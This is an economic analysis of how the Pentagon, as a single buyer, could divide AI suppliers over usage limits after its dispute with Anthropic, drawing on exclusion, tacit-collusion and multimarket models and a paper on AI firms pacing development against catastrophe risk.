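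Anthropic can also lose business that the narrow sanction does not prohibit. A defence contractor that uses Claude in one department has to keep it out of its military work, which means checking software, training staff and answering auditors. It may be cheaper to stop using Claude altogether. In Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors*, attorneys at Blank Rome suggest that contractors assess whether to do so.

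Law360's *DC Circ. Anthropic Ruling Could Chill Contractor Speech* suggests that the ruling could also make contractors more careful about publicising their disputes with the Pentagon. A firm that refuses quietly gives up most of *R*. If the D.C. Circuit is right that the refusal itself justified exclusion, staying quiet also gives little protection from that sanction. Lin saw the deterrence as deliberate. She wrote that a public example works by deterring third parties, and that the audience here was presumably other AI companies and defence contractors. When several suppliers are deciding at once, a buyer that can raise one supplier's expected loss from refusing can use that power to discourage the others.

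Anthropic's petition of 13 October asks the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. The company argues that the panel let the department act without prior process and overlooked plain evidence of retaliation, Constantin reports. It also warns that the decision exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. If the full court adopts Henderson's reading, *p* will fall for any supplier that states its limits openly, because the department would again need a reason to suspect sabotage. If the court leaves the ruling in place, a firm that refuses alone should expect to lose both its contract and its place in the Pentagon's supply chain.

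## How a single buyer can split a group of sellers

A supplier may expect to lose its contract and its place in the supply chain if it refuses alone, but still refuse if it believes its rivals will too. Whether that belief is enough depends on four payoffs. In the table, *j* is what each of two firms gets if both refuse, *h* is what a firm gets by holding out alone, *d* is what it gets by taking the deal alone, and *s* is what each gets if both accept and share the work. Firm A's payoff is listed first.

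| | B refuses | B accepts |
|---|---|---|
| **A refuses** | *j*, *j* | *h*, *d* |
| **A accepts** | *d*, *h* | *s*, *s* |

Suppose both firms prefer joint refusal to joint acceptance, so *j* > *s*. A firm that expects its rival to refuse compares *d* with *j*, and a firm that expects its rival to accept compares *s* with *h*. If *d* > *j* and *s* > *h*, each firm does better by accepting whatever its rival does, and the firms are in a prisoner's dilemma. If *j* > *d* and *s* > *h*, each firm does better by refusing only if its rival also refuses, which makes the game a stag hunt. If *d* > *j* and *h* > *s*, each firm does better by accepting only if its rival refuses, which makes the game chicken.

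With *j* kept at 4 and *s* at 2, as in the earlier example, changing the other two numbers is enough to produce all three games. The last column omits equilibria in which firms choose at random.

| | Accept alone (*d*) | Refuse alone (*h*) | Equilibria |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 6 | −2 | Both accept |
| Stag hunt | 3 | −2 | Both refuse, or both accept |
| Chicken | 6 | 3 | One accepts and the other refuses |

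Whether the firms are in a prisoner's dilemma or a stag hunt affects which remedies work. In a prisoner's dilemma, the two chief executives could agree that joint refusal is best for both and still accept the next morning, because talking does not change the payoffs. Something has to make accepting alone less attractive, such as a law, a customer backlash or the loss of a rival's future cooperation. In a stag hunt, a believable assurance that the other firm will refuse is enough, since neither firm wants to accept alone.

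In chicken, an early public refusal can backfire because the rival learns that the whole contract is available, whereas in a stag hunt it would reassure the rival. A threat to retaliate by accepting too is also hard to believe, because carrying it out would cut the firm's own payoff from 3 to 2. Chicken is plausible if customers reward the only firm that refuses. Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows* reported that Anthropic rose to the top of Apple's download charts in the days after it stood up to the Pentagon.

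Government sanctions change *h*. If a threat cuts *h* from 3 to −2, the game changes from chicken to the prisoner's dilemma in the table, and the buyer gets two suppliers instead of one.

The events of February 2026 do not show which game the firms were playing. OpenAI announced its classified deal within hours of the action against Anthropic, which fits chicken or a prisoner's dilemma, but also fits a stag hunt if OpenAI expected its rivals to accept, as xAI already had. If OpenAI is right that its contract preserves its limits, accepting was worth more to it than it is in these simple games.

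### Why unequal offers can defeat a united group

The payoffs in the table are fixed, but a large buyer can choose many of them. Economists study this as "contracting with externalities," in which one party makes separate contracts with several others and each contract affects those who have not signed.

*Naked Exclusion* (Rasmusen, Ramseyer and Wiley, 1991) studies a monopolist that asks its customers to promise not to buy from rivals. The customers would be better off if nobody signed, because a competitor would then enter and prices would fall. But the competitor needs a minimum number of customers to cover its costs. If the competitor needs 15 customers out of 100, the monopolist can keep it out by signing up 86. A customer who expects the others to sign loses nothing by signing too, so the monopolist may get the signatures for very little.

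Approaching customers in turn can make this cheaper. In one of the paper's examples, the monopolist needs to sign 90 of 100 customers, would earn 10 from each of the 100, and would leave each 14 worse off. Paying 14 to 90 customers would cost 1,260, more than the 1,000 it would earn. But suppose it has already paid 70 customers a total of 980, which it cannot recover. Signing 20 more would cost 280 and secure 300 from the remaining 30 customers, so it would go ahead. Every customer can see this, so the next one cannot prevent exclusion by refusing and has no reason to insist on 14. Once the first 70 customers realise that exclusion will succeed even if one of them refuses, the monopolist can sign them for nothing too.

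Segal and Whinston corrected parts of this analysis in a 2000 comment, showing that the monopolist does not need its customers to be disorganised if it can offer some of them better terms than others. It can pay some customers enough that they will sign regardless of what the others do, and the rest then have little to gain by refusing.

The same method works on sellers. Suppose three firms each get 10 if all of them refuse the buyer's terms. Each rival that accepts makes the buyer need a refusing firm less, which lowers that firm's payoff by 6. A refusing firm gets 10 if no rival accepts, 4 if one does and −2 if both do. A firm that accepts gets the value of its offer minus whatever the limit was worth to it.

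The buyer offers A slightly more than 10. A accepts because it could not do better by refusing, even if both rivals also refused. B can see this and knows it will get at most 4 by refusing, so it accepts an offer slightly above 4. C would then get −2 by refusing, so it accepts anything slightly better. With this set of offers, called a divide-and-conquer offer, the firms end up with about 12 between them instead of 30, although none of them has made a mistake or misjudged another's intentions.

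If the buyer must offer all three firms the same terms, it can no longer do this. For any offer worth between −2 and 10, joint refusal is an equilibrium, because a firm that accepted alone would get less than the 10 it gets by refusing. Joint acceptance is also an equilibrium, because a firm that refused alone would get −2. This is a three-player stag hunt, so the outcome depends on how confident each firm is that the others will refuse. If a firm thinks each rival will accept with probability *q*, refusing is worth 10 − 12*q* on average. Against an offer of 4, it should refuse only if *q* is below one half. An offer of 7 lowers that threshold to one quarter.

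Segal (1999), in *Contracting with Externalities*, put many situations of this kind into one framework. Let *r<sub>i</sub>* be what firm *i* would get by refusing while everyone else accepts, and let *W* be the total value of the contracts to the buyer and the firms together. If the buyer can get its preferred equilibrium, it pays each firm just enough to match *r<sub>i</sub>* and keeps

*W* − (*r*<sub>1</sub> + *r*<sub>2</sub> + … + *r<sub>n</sub>*).

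The buyer can therefore gain by making refusal worse, even if the contracts create no extra value. If rivals' contracts had no effect on a refuser, this incentive would disappear, and the buyer would choose the contracts that maximised *W*. *W* also leaves out everyone who is not a party to the contracts, which in a dispute over surveillance includes the people under surveillance.

Segal (2003), in *Coordination and discrimination in contracting with externalities*, examined two restrictions on the buyer. One stops it from steering the firms towards its preferred equilibrium, and the other from offering them different contracts. In the three-firm example, the restrictions produce the following totals for the firms if the buyer gets them all to accept as cheaply as it can.

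| | Each firm expects its rivals to accept | The firms trust one another to refuse whenever joint refusal is an equilibrium |
|---|---|---|
| **Unequal offers allowed** | About −6 | About 12 |
| **Equal offers required** | About −6 | About 30 |

Equal treatment is worth 18 to the firms if they trust one another. If each instead expects the others to accept, it is worth nothing, because the buyer can offer all three the same amount, slightly more than −2. Segal found that when each firm becomes more willing to accept as others accept, as in the example, the restrictions reduce how much the buyer contracts for. They have little or no effect when acceptance by others makes a firm less willing, as in the game of chicken.

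Landeo and Spier (2009), in *Naked Exclusion*, tested the theory with people playing the monopolist and its customers. When the monopolist had to make equal offers, letting the customers communicate reduced exclusion and led to more generous offers. When it could discriminate by offering customers different terms, communication led it to make divide-and-conquer offers. If the customers could communicate, exclusion was more likely when the monopolist could discriminate. This suggests that communication protects a group much better when offers have to be equal, though an experiment cannot show how AI companies would act with billions of dollars at stake.

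Even a group that coordinates perfectly may not hold out forever. Genicot and Ray (2006), in *Contracts and externalities*, assumed that firms never fail to coordinate and that each firm's payoff from staying out rises with the number of others still uncommitted. If the buyer can approach each firm only once, it first makes good but unequal offers to several firms at once. It then approaches the rest one by one with much worse offers, close to the lowest amount a firm could get by staying out. If the buyer can return to firms that refused, they may be able to delay it, but they eventually give in. In an earlier version, Genicot and Ray (2003), in *Contracts and Externalities*, found that the longest possible delay grows without limit as the discount factor (the weight a firm gives to next period's profit) approaches 1. Even so, the firms' average payoff stays clearly below what they would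 get if all remained free.

### Separate talks, deadlines and the first to accept

The Pentagon's conduct had several of these features, though no public document shows that officials set out to divide the firms. It had a separate contract with each of the four firms and negotiated usage limits with each separately. When Hegseth told Amodei on 24 February that no other vendor had raised such concerns, he gave Amodei a reason to raise *q*, though he may simply have been reporting what he knew.

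Employees at two of the rivals, Google and OpenAI, accused the Pentagon of trying to divide the companies "with fear that the other will give in", in an open letter quoted in Axios' *Google, OpenAI workers push for military AI limits*. They wrote that this strategy "only works if none of us know where the others stand". More than 160 people from Google and more than 40 from OpenAI had signed by the evening of 26 February.

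The letter's argument holds for equal offers but is too optimistic about unequal ones. In the three-firm example, knowing exactly what A and B will do can lead C to accept. The signatures were also weak evidence of what the companies themselves would do, since Google's parent employed nearly 200,000 people.

Secrecy can also hurt the buyer. Segal compared public offers with private ones, where each firm sees only its own offer. He assumed that a firm receiving an unexpected private offer does not change its beliefs about its rivals' offers. If so, the buyer can never do better with private offers than with public ones it is committed to, because it cannot use one firm's contract to influence another. A buyer in the Pentagon's position would therefore want everyone to know which firms had accepted, but it might prefer to hide any concession that other firms could also ask for.

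Deadlines make it harder for firms to coordinate. Rasmusen and colleagues note that a monopolist can use "sudden exploding offers", which expire before customers have time to talk. Hegseth gave Anthropic three days. That was enough time for employees to organise a letter and for Altman to write a memo, but hardly enough for competing companies to agree on a position, get legal advice and convince one another that they would keep to it. However, the negotiation had been going on since the previous autumn, and a deadline is an ordinary way to end a long negotiation, so the short deadline alone does not show that the Pentagon meant to prevent a joint refusal.

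The example also shows why firms might race to accept. The first firm the buyer approaches, A, gets slightly more than 10, while the last, C, gets slightly more than −2, so a firm that expects the group to break up eventually would rather be first. But this advantage disappears if every firm can see that the buyer will continue after a refusal and win over the remaining firms. A then knows that B and C will accept even if it refuses, so A also has to settle for slightly more than −2.

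xAI accepted first, but OpenAI accepted when the Pentagon's need for a replacement was greatest. Curry (2026), in *Pentagon Adds Nvidia, Microsoft, Amazon, and Reflection AI to Classified AI Push*, lists xAI, OpenAI and Google as already on board when the next group joined in May. If Genicot and Ray's pattern applies, the later firms should have received worse terms. Outsiders cannot yet check this. The Intercept obtained a contract covering OpenAI's classified deployment, but in September it was still waiting for the government to release the equivalent papers from the other firms.

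### OpenAI's request for equal terms

According to OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), the company not only requested equal terms but also asked the department to try to resolve its dispute with Anthropic, and told the government that Anthropic should not be designated a supply-chain risk. These were helpful requests for a competitor to make. If the buyer in the example had to offer every firm what it offered A, the three firms would get at least 30 instead of 12.

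The timing of OpenAI's request for equal terms made it much less useful for joint refusal. Equal terms help firms refuse together if the rule applies before any of them signs. Once A has accepted, B and C can get at most 4 by refusing, even if the buyer then promises to treat everyone alike. OpenAI also did not announce any right to cancel its contract if the department turned the request down.

Equal terms could still have helped if OpenAI's contract really protects the limits, because all the labs could then have accepted it and kept the limits without anyone needing to refuse. The contract allows "all lawful purposes", but OpenAI says it runs the model only in the cloud, keeps control of its safety software and involves staff with security clearances. OpenAI can terminate the contract if the government breaks the terms. On 2 March it announced additional wording that rules out intentional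 domestic surveillance of Americans, including through commercially acquired personal data.

The surveillance wording addresses much of Anthropic's concern about purchased data, although the meaning of "intentionally" could be disputed. The weapons clause is weaker because it prohibits the model from independently directing autonomous weapons only where law, regulation or department policy requires human control. OpenAI replies that the contract will hold the department to today's laws and policies even if they change. That would stop the Pentagon from loosening the standard later, but it is still the Pentagon's standard and not the separate prohibition Anthropic wanted.

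The same wording could also have protected Anthropic less. OpenAI's safeguards rely on a cloud service where it can run its own checks. Anthropic had no such access to Claude on the department's systems, so it would probably have had to change how it delivered the model to get equivalent protection.

The department has not said publicly how it answered the request. The common wording in its May announcement does not show whether the other suppliers received OpenAI's safeguards. In July Warren complained that the department was releasing "no meaningful information about contractual guardrails".

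### What the buyer can do without a supplier

More suppliers strengthen the buyer. If *n* firms each get *v* from joint refusal and a refuser loses *b* for each rival that accepts, a divide-and-conquer offer leaves them with a total of about

*nv* − *bn*(*n* − 1)/2.

With *v* = 10 and *b* = 6, three firms get 12 in total. Adding a fourth lowers the total to 4, because the buyer can offer the fourth firm slightly more than −8. The formula exaggerates the effect in a crowded market, where the tenth acceptance probably hurts a refuser less than the first. A new supplier also matters only if it can do the work, so the list of companies in the May deals overstates the change.

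The Pentagon has been adding alternative suppliers on its unclassified systems too. On 31 August it announced that ChatGPT and Grok had joined Google's Gemini on GenAI.mil (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*). Each addition makes it easier to replace a supplier that later objects to a new use.

Open-weight models could help the buyer even more. Their makers publish the trained parameters, so anyone with suitable computers can run them. A maker cannot take back a copy the department already has, and it would struggle to enforce a usage limit on it. DW describes Reflection, one of the companies in the May deals, as a startup making open-source AI. If such a model is good enough for the disputed use, the department can go ahead even if every other supplier refuses, which lowers *j* for all of them. A government-built model would have the same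 effect, but the government would have to compete with these companies for researchers and computing power.

A buyer has less leverage when one firm's model is far ahead of the rest. Suppose the leading firm loses only 1, instead of 6, for each rival that accepts, because the others cannot do its work. Even if both rivals have signed, the buyer must still offer the leader slightly more than 8. The buyer does better to sign the leader first, at slightly more than 10, because that lowers the offers needed for the other two to 4 and −2. This may be one reason to press hard on the strongest supplier, though the Pentagon also had the simpler reason that it already depended on Claude.

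The difficulty of replacing a supplier also protects it, at least for a while. The Pentagon's move off Claude took more than six months. Vincent reports that Michael said the change had "been great", and that some users preferred newer versions of ChatGPT and found Grok faster. Michael was defending his own policy, so this is weak evidence that the change caused little disruption. Another official told Vincent that 20 minutes with Claude at home could replace four hours on government systems, but blamed restrictions on the government platform, such as the inability to build agents. The comparison therefore does not show that Claude was better than its replacements.

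A military that relies on a deployed model is vulnerable to the supplier only if the supplier can withhold something. Anthropic could not withdraw the copies of Claude already in use, so its leverage came from future versions and technical support. That leverage shrank as rivals took over the work.

### Unequal convictions and a buyer that wants security

Unlike the three identical firms in the example, the real suppliers differ from one another. Anthropic refused despite the threats, while xAI accepted without publicly asking for any limit. The example also assumes that the buyer wants all three firms, but the Pentagon needed only enough capable suppliers to do its work, so it could leave out a firm that demanded too much. The number of firms needed for a joint refusal is therefore a separate question.

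A firm with unusually strong convictions can still make refusal safer for the others. If C will refuse at any price, B can lose at most 6, because only A might accept. The buyer then has to offer A slightly more than 10 and B slightly more than 4, and it cannot push either of them down to −2. But this works only if C's rivals believe it will never accept, and Anthropic's rivals could see that it was still exchanging contract drafts with the Pentagon.

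Those drafts also differ from the theory, in which the buyer usually makes take-it-or-leave-it offers. Rasmusen and colleagues point out that this assumption matters when the monopolist approaches customers in turn, because a customer whose signature is essential could otherwise demand most of the profit. A supplier that the Pentagon could not replace might bargain similarly, over wording as well as money.

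The theory may also be wrong about what the Pentagon wants. The buyer in the example tries to get acceptance as cheaply as possible, but a military department may care much more about having a model that works in a crisis. Fudan University's *Drawing the Line* (2026) notes that the department presented its May deals as a way to avoid dependence on one vendor. A buyer with that aim might pay several suppliers well and keep more of them than it needs.

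Hegseth's instruction of 9 January fits this account at least as well as it fits a plan to divide the firms. It covered every AI contract, so it was closer to a uniform offer than to a set of unequal ones, although OpenAI's additional safeguards show there was some room for separate terms. In the example, a uniform offer gives firms that trust one another a chance to refuse together and win better terms. But a buyer that puts security of supply first might respond to a joint refusal by investing in open-weight or in-house models, even if they cost more and perform worse.

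## When repeated dealing keeps firms to a shared limit

The bargaining described so far happens once. In practice, a supplier that accepts the Pentagon's terms today will compete with the same rivals for the next contract, and those rivals can respond. The prospect of a response can sustain a joint commitment without a signed agreement, even in a prisoner's dilemma, where every firm would accept the terms if there were only one contract to win. Economists have studied this mostly in industries where competitors keep prices high without discussing them, a practice called tacit collusion.

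### How patient the firms have to be

The standard analysis goes back to Friedman (1971), in *A Non-cooperative Equilibrium for Supergames* (a supergame is a game that the same players repeat). Suppose each firm keeps the limit for as long as every other firm has kept it. After any defection, all of them accept the buyer's terms in every later period. Let *C* be a firm's payoff per period while the limit holds, *D* its payoff in the period when it defects, and *P* its payoff per period after the commitment collapses. With a discount factor of *δ*, a firm that always keeps the limit gets

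*C* + *δC* + *δ*²*C* + … = *C* / (1 − *δ*).

A firm that defects gets *D* once and *P* from then on, which is worth

*D* + *δP* / (1 − *δ*).

Keeping the limit is at least as good as defecting if

*δ* ≥ (*D* − *C*) / (*D* − *P*).

With *C* = 4, *D* = 10 and *P* = 2, the threshold is 6 ÷ 8, or 0.75. If a period lasts a year, the limit holds among firms that discount future profit at up to 33% a year. If a larger contract raises *D* to 20 and the other payoffs stay the same, the threshold rises to 16 ÷ 18, or about 0.89, which corresponds to a discount rate of 12.5%. A firm that discounts at 20% would keep the limit in the first case and break it in the second.

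A firm's discount factor depends on more than interest rates. *The Economics of Tacit Collusion* (Ivaldi, Jullien and colleagues, 2003), a report on merger control for the European Commission, showed that the risk of losing its place in the market lowers it. If a firm has a discount factor of 0.9 but a 20% chance each year of being driven out by a newcomer's invention, its effective discount factor is 0.9 × 0.8, or 0.72, which is too low for the first example. Growth raises the effective factor because it makes future profit larger relative to today's. If all the payoffs also grow by 25% a year, the factor rises to 0.90. AI firms face both fast growth and fast innovation, so it is hard to say how high their effective discount factors are. Ivaldi and colleagues thought there was little scope for collusion in markets driven by innovation.

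The condition is simpler for a price cartel of *n* equal firms. Each firm earns 1/*n* of the cartel's profit, a firm that slightly undercuts the others earns all of it for one period, and the price war that follows reduces everyone's profit to zero. The threshold is therefore 1 − 1/*n*, which is 0.5 for two firms, 0.75 for four and 0.875 for eight. If the shares are unequal, a firm with share *s* has a threshold of 1 − *s*, so the smallest firm is the most tempted to cheat. Anthropic's rivals were in a similar position at the start of 2026, when they had little classified work and could win much more.

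A price cartel can discourage a member from cheating by giving it a larger share of the market. AI firms cannot easily do this for one another, because the Pentagon decides who gets its orders.

Meeting the condition makes a shared limit possible but does not guarantee one. If every firm expects the others to accept the buyer's terms, accepting in every period is still an equilibrium. Fudenberg and Maskin proved in 1986 that sufficiently patient players can sustain a very wide range of outcomes, and the theory does not predict which of them will occur. In theory, it also makes no difference how far firms exceed the threshold, but people seem to behave as if it does. *The critical discount factor as a measure for cartel stability?* (Bruttel) reports experiments with pairs of competing sellers that supported the intuition that a higher threshold makes cooperation harder to sustain.

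### When retaliation does not hurt the defector

In a price cartel, a price war hurts the defector because it has to sell at the lower price too. Suppliers that share a usage limit can instead punish a defector by dropping the limit themselves. The defector then loses its exclusive position and has to share the work again. But it shared the work before it defected, so it ends up worse off than at the start only if it valued the limit or if the limit's collapse harms it in some other way.

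The condition shows how much this matters. It can also be written as

*δ* ≥ 1 − (*C* − *P*) / (*D* − *P*),

where *C* − *P* is what the firm loses each period once the limit has gone. The next table keeps *D* at 10 and *P* at 2 and changes only that loss.

| Loss per period after the collapse (*C* − *P*) | Payoff while the limit holds (*C*) | Lowest discount factor at which the firm keeps the limit |
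|---|---|---|
| 4 | 6 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 4 | 0.75 |
| 1 | 3 | 0.875 |
| 0 | 2 | None |
| −1 | 1 | None |

If *P* is at least as high as *C*, the threshold is 1 or more, so no firm that discounts the future at all is patient enough to keep the limit. A supplier that sees the limit only as a lost sale is in this position, particularly if the Pentagon pays more for unrestricted models. If xAI placed no value on a limit, the threat that OpenAI and Google would also drop theirs gave it no reason to wait.

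Even a firm without strong convictions can suffer the loss if its engineers leave, foreign customers come to distrust American models in general, or Congress responds to a scandal with rules that bind the whole industry. Customers and staff can also punish the defector directly, which lowers *D*. If *D* falls below *C*, the game becomes a stag hunt.

The government can raise the threshold by penalizing joint refusal. If expected sanctions reduce *C* from 4 to 3, the discount factor the firms need rises from 0.75 to 0.875. At *C* = 2, the commitment fails however patient the firms are.

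Retaliation also has to be believable. Ivaldi and colleagues say that the punishment must hurt the defector enough and that the other firms must find it in their own interest to carry it out. In the prisoner's dilemma, a firm whose rival has accepted does better by accepting too, so its threat to do so is believable. That threat is much less believable from a firm like Anthropic, which kept refusing after its rivals had signed. A supplier that will never drop the limit cannot punish a defector by dropping it. Its convictions make joint refusal safer for the other firms, but they also leave a defector with more of the work.

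A further weakness is that once the limit collapses, every firm would rather have it back. In the example, each firm then gets 2 per period but would get 4 under the limit. A defector can propose a fresh start, and its rivals have good reason to accept. If it expects quick forgiveness, the threat of permanent collapse does little to deter it. Forgiveness may not be enough to restore usage limits, though, since the buyer would also have to give up access it already has under contract.

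### Large contracts and saved-up orders

The size of a contract matters only relative to the payoffs the firms expect later. With *C* = 4, *D* = 10 and *P* = 2 as before, and a discount factor of 0.8, a firm that defects gains 6 now and loses 2 in every later period. Those later losses are worth 8 today, so the firm keeps the limit. If all the payoffs double permanently, the gain is 12 and the later loss is 16, so the firm still keeps the limit. But if they double only in the current period, the gain is 12 and the later loss is still 8, so the firm defects.

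*A Supergame-Theoretic Model of Price Wars during Booms* (Rotemberg and Saloner, 1986) bases a theory of cartels on this asymmetry. The reward for cheating depends on today's demand, while the punishment depends on later demand. Firms that understand this lower their price during a boom, which makes cheating less tempting and prevents a complete breakdown. An earlier version, *A Supergame-Theoretic Model of Business Cycles and Price Wars During Booms* (Rotemberg and Saloner, 1984), pointed to price wars among railroads in the 1880s and car makers in the 1950s, both at times of high demand. Later evidence is mixed. *Business Cycles and Oligopoly Supergames* found little evidence of price wars in booms or recessions across American manufacturing, although prices in high-margin industries did move against the business cycle more than other prices.

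For AI suppliers, a war or an unusually large contract would be the equivalent of a boom. A cartel can respond to a boom by cutting its price slightly. A ban on fully autonomous weapons is harder to relax slightly, but firms could agree to narrow it or allow a temporary exception. A commitment that can't be partly relaxed is more likely to break completely when demand peaks.

A large buyer can create a peak deliberately. In the model of Snyder (1996), in *A dynamic theory of countervailing power*, one buyer needs a unit of a product each period and can postpone its purchases. An order that waits one period keeps a fraction *θ* of its value. By saving up orders and buying them all at once, the buyer offers a much larger prize to any seller that undercuts the others. With *N* sellers, full collusion requires

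*δ* ≥ (*N* − 1) / (*N* − *θ*).

If orders lose all their value when delayed, *θ* is 0 and the threshold is the familiar 1 − 1/*N*. With *θ* = 0.75, the threshold rises from 0.5 to 0.8 for two sellers and from 0.75 to about 0.92 for four. The sellers know that the buyer could wait, so they lower their price in advance and the buyer does not have to wait. With two sellers, a buyer that loses little enough by waiting can keep about a fifth of the gains from trade, however patient the sellers are.

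Snyder took an example from military purchasing. In 1955 and 1956, five makers of the antibiotic tetracycline submitted identical bids of $19.1884 a bottle to the Veterans Administration, whose largest order was for 30,000 bottles. In October 1956 the armed services' medical purchasing agency asked for 94,000 bottles. Two firms bid the usual price, Bristol-Myers bid $18.97, and Lederle bid $11.00. Snyder (1998) later applied the same reasoning to the arrival of a large buyer in a market of smaller ones. Ivaldi and colleagues mention that the US government has bought vaccines in bulk to break up collusion. Buying in bulk makes each auction more valuable and delays the next one.

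The Pentagon's July 2025 agreements, by contrast, called for the four firms to compete for a series of small, frequent task orders. In these models, a joint commitment is easier to sustain under that arrangement than under one large award. A single competition for all classified work, with an all-lawful-uses clause as a condition of entry, would put far more pressure on the commitment. How much the Pentagon would lose by waiting to combine its orders depends on the use. A commander who needs a model during a conflict loses a great deal by waiting, while an office buying software for paperwork may lose almost nothing, especially if next year's model will be better.

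### Winners that are hard to replace

Friedman's condition assumes that a defector enjoys its advantage for one period before its rivals respond. If the contract lasts several years, or the buyer builds its systems around the winner's model, the advantage lasts longer. Suppose the defector gets *D* for *T* years and *P* after that. The condition becomes

*δ<sup>T</sup>* ≥ (*D* − *C*) / (*D* − *P*).

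The next table gives the highest annual discount rate at which a firm would still keep the limit, with *C* = 4 and *P* = 2.

| Years before rivals can take back the work | *D* = 10 | *D* = 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33% | 12.5% |
| 2 | 15% | 6% |
| 5 | 6% | 2% |

Keeping to a shared limit therefore takes much more patience under two-year contracts than under annual ones, and under five-year contracts it takes more than many fast-growing companies are likely to have.

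Integration can also turn the defector's early advantage into a permanent lead. Suppose that after the collapse the defector keeps enough extra business to raise its *P* from 2 to 3. The threshold then rises from 0.75 to 6 ÷ 7, or about 0.86. If the extra business raises *P* to 4, the defector does as well without the limit as with it, so rivals can't deter it by threatening to drop the limit. Ivaldi and colleagues describe the same problem in markets where customers become locked in to one product, which increases the gain from cheating and leaves rivals fewer ways to retaliate.

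The Pentagon's experience with Claude suggests that a defector's lead is substantial but temporary. Once the department decided to replace Claude, Anthropic's head start on the classified networks lasted only months, so a defector cannot count on several years of exclusive work. The Pentagon also wants to move tasks freely between models, which shortens the defector's advantage further.

### Retaliation in other markets

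Rivals that cannot hurt a firm in defence contracting may be able to hurt it in other markets. *Multimarket Contact and Collusive Behavior* (Bernheim and Whinston, 1990) shows when contact across several markets makes cooperation easier. If the threat of retaliation in one market is stronger than it needs to be to sustain cooperation there, firms can use the excess to support cooperation in another market, by treating a defection in either as a defection in both.

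Suppose the suppliers also exchange warnings about cyberattacks on their models. Each gets 2 per period from the exchange, 3 in a period when it takes the warnings and gives none, and 1 after the exchange ends. The exchange alone needs a discount factor of 0.5, and the usage limit alone needs 0.75. If the firms link them, a defector would break both at once, so the payoffs add up:

| | Keep | Defect once | After the collapse | Threshold |
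|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usage limit | 4 | 10 | 2 | 0.75 |
| Warning exchange | 2 | 3 | 1 | 0.50 |
| Both linked | 6 | 13 | 3 | 0.70 |

Firms with a discount factor of 0.72 could then keep the limit, which they could not do without the link. The gain is modest here because the exchange is small compared with the contract. There would be no gain if the two arrangements had the same threshold separately, because linking them would increase the temptation and the punishment by the same proportion. Thomas (1998), in *Multimarket Contact and Imperfect Information*, illustrated the effect with two markets that need discount factors of 0.5 and about 0.71 separately, but only about 0.62 when linked.

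Airlines provide some evidence. *Does Multimarket Contact Facilitate Tacit Collusion?* found that carriers that met on few routes did not cooperate in setting fares, while those that met on many coordinated almost perfectly. Additional contact affected cooperation only between carriers that previously had little or moderate contact.

AI companies also meet in many markets, and their commercial business is far larger than their defence business. The threat of retaliation in commercial markets could strongly deter a firm from breaking a shared limit, but only if the firms cooperate there in some valuable way that they could end. If they already compete as hard as they can for business customers, they cannot punish a defector by competing harder. Competition law restricts what form such cooperation may take.

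Linking markets also means that a mistake in one can end cooperation in the others. Thomas gives an example in which each of two markets has a one-in-four chance of a bad result that looks like cheating. If the firms treat the markets separately, cooperation fails in both with a probability of 1/16. If they end all cooperation after trouble in either, that probability rises to 7/16. Suppliers that tied their security cooperation to a usage limit could lose that cooperation over a misunderstanding about whether a contract clause broke the limit.

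The government used a similar link against Anthropic when it extended the dispute beyond the contract. The government can do this more easily than a group of competing sellers because it does not have to coordinate with anyone outside itself.

### Restraint when firms share the danger

Firms may also hold back because going ahead would hurt them directly. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) examines this in a model of two AI firms that choose how fast to develop their technology. Fudenberg and Koh wrote it in September, as industry leaders were proposing to slow frontier development. The model has no buyer, contract or government sanctions, so it does not cover procurement.

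At every moment, each firm chooses a speed between 0 (pausing) and 1 (racing), and its capability is the sum of its past progress. A safety threshold, which represents the state of safety research and institutions, advances at a fixed speed *g* between 0 and 1. There is no danger while the more capable firm is at or below the threshold. Once that firm is above it, a disaster can strike at any time, and the risk stays the same or grows the further above it the firm gets. A disaster permanently ends both firms' profits. Pausing does not remove the danger at once, because existing models remain risky until the threshold catches up.

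Before any disaster, firm *i* with capability *A<sub>i</sub>* and a rival with capability *A<sub>j</sub>* earns profit at the rate

exp(*αA<sub>i</sub>* − *βA<sub>j</sub>*), with *α* > *β* > 0.

A firm's profit rises at rate *α* with its own progress and falls at rate *β* with its rival's. If the two advance together, each firm's profit still rises, at rate *α* − *β*. Development costs nothing in the model, so a firm's only reasons to slow down are danger and its rival's response.

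Fudenberg and Koh compare two patterns of behaviour. In the racing pattern, both firms always go at full speed. In the pacing pattern, two firms at the safety threshold advance at speed *g*, the same speed as safety. A firm that has fallen behind races to catch up, while the leader may continue for a while and then wait. Even in this pattern, both firms race if they are already far above the threshold, because they would lose growth during a long pause and still be exposed.

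The outcome depends on the effective hazard, the paper's term for the total risk of racing from the safety threshold, expressed as one constant rate.

| Effective hazard | Which patterns are equilibria |
|---|---|
| Below (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*) | Racing only |
| Between (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*) and (1 − *g*)*α* | Both racing and pacing |
| Above (1 − *g*)*α* | Pacing only |

Both boundaries compare the hazard with profit growth. A racing firm gains 1 − *g* more capability per unit of time than a pacing firm. If both race, their profits grow faster by (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*) than if both pace. When the hazard is below this lower boundary, joint racing gives both firms a higher payoff than joint pacing, and either firm can secure at least the joint-racing payoff by racing. The upper boundary applies to a firm whose rival will race whatever it does. Slowing down reduces that firm's profit growth by (1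 − *g*)*α* and does not reduce the harm from its rival's progress, so it slows down only if the hazard is greater than (1 − *g*)*α*.

In the middle region, both firms prefer pacing, but neither can bring it about alone. Fudenberg and Koh give an example with *α* = 2, *β* = 1, *g* = 0.5 and an effective hazard of 0.9, in which a small leader at the safety threshold faces a rival that always races. The leader gets 0.3448 per unit of its initial profit rate if it races immediately, but 0.3396 if it slows down until the rival catches up and then races again. As in a stag hunt, a firm needs some assurance about its rival before it will slow down.

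Faster safety progress lowers both boundaries. With *α* = 2 and *β* = 1, they are 0.5 and 1 when *g* is 0.5, and 0.1 and 0.2 when *g* is 0.9. If the hazard above the threshold is a constant 0.3, the first case allows only racing and the second only pacing. Faster safety progress makes racing both less rewarding and a little less dangerous, and the paper shows that the smaller reward matters more. However, if risk rises in proportion to the distance above the threshold, racing can remain an equilibrium even when safety advances almost as fast as the firms can.

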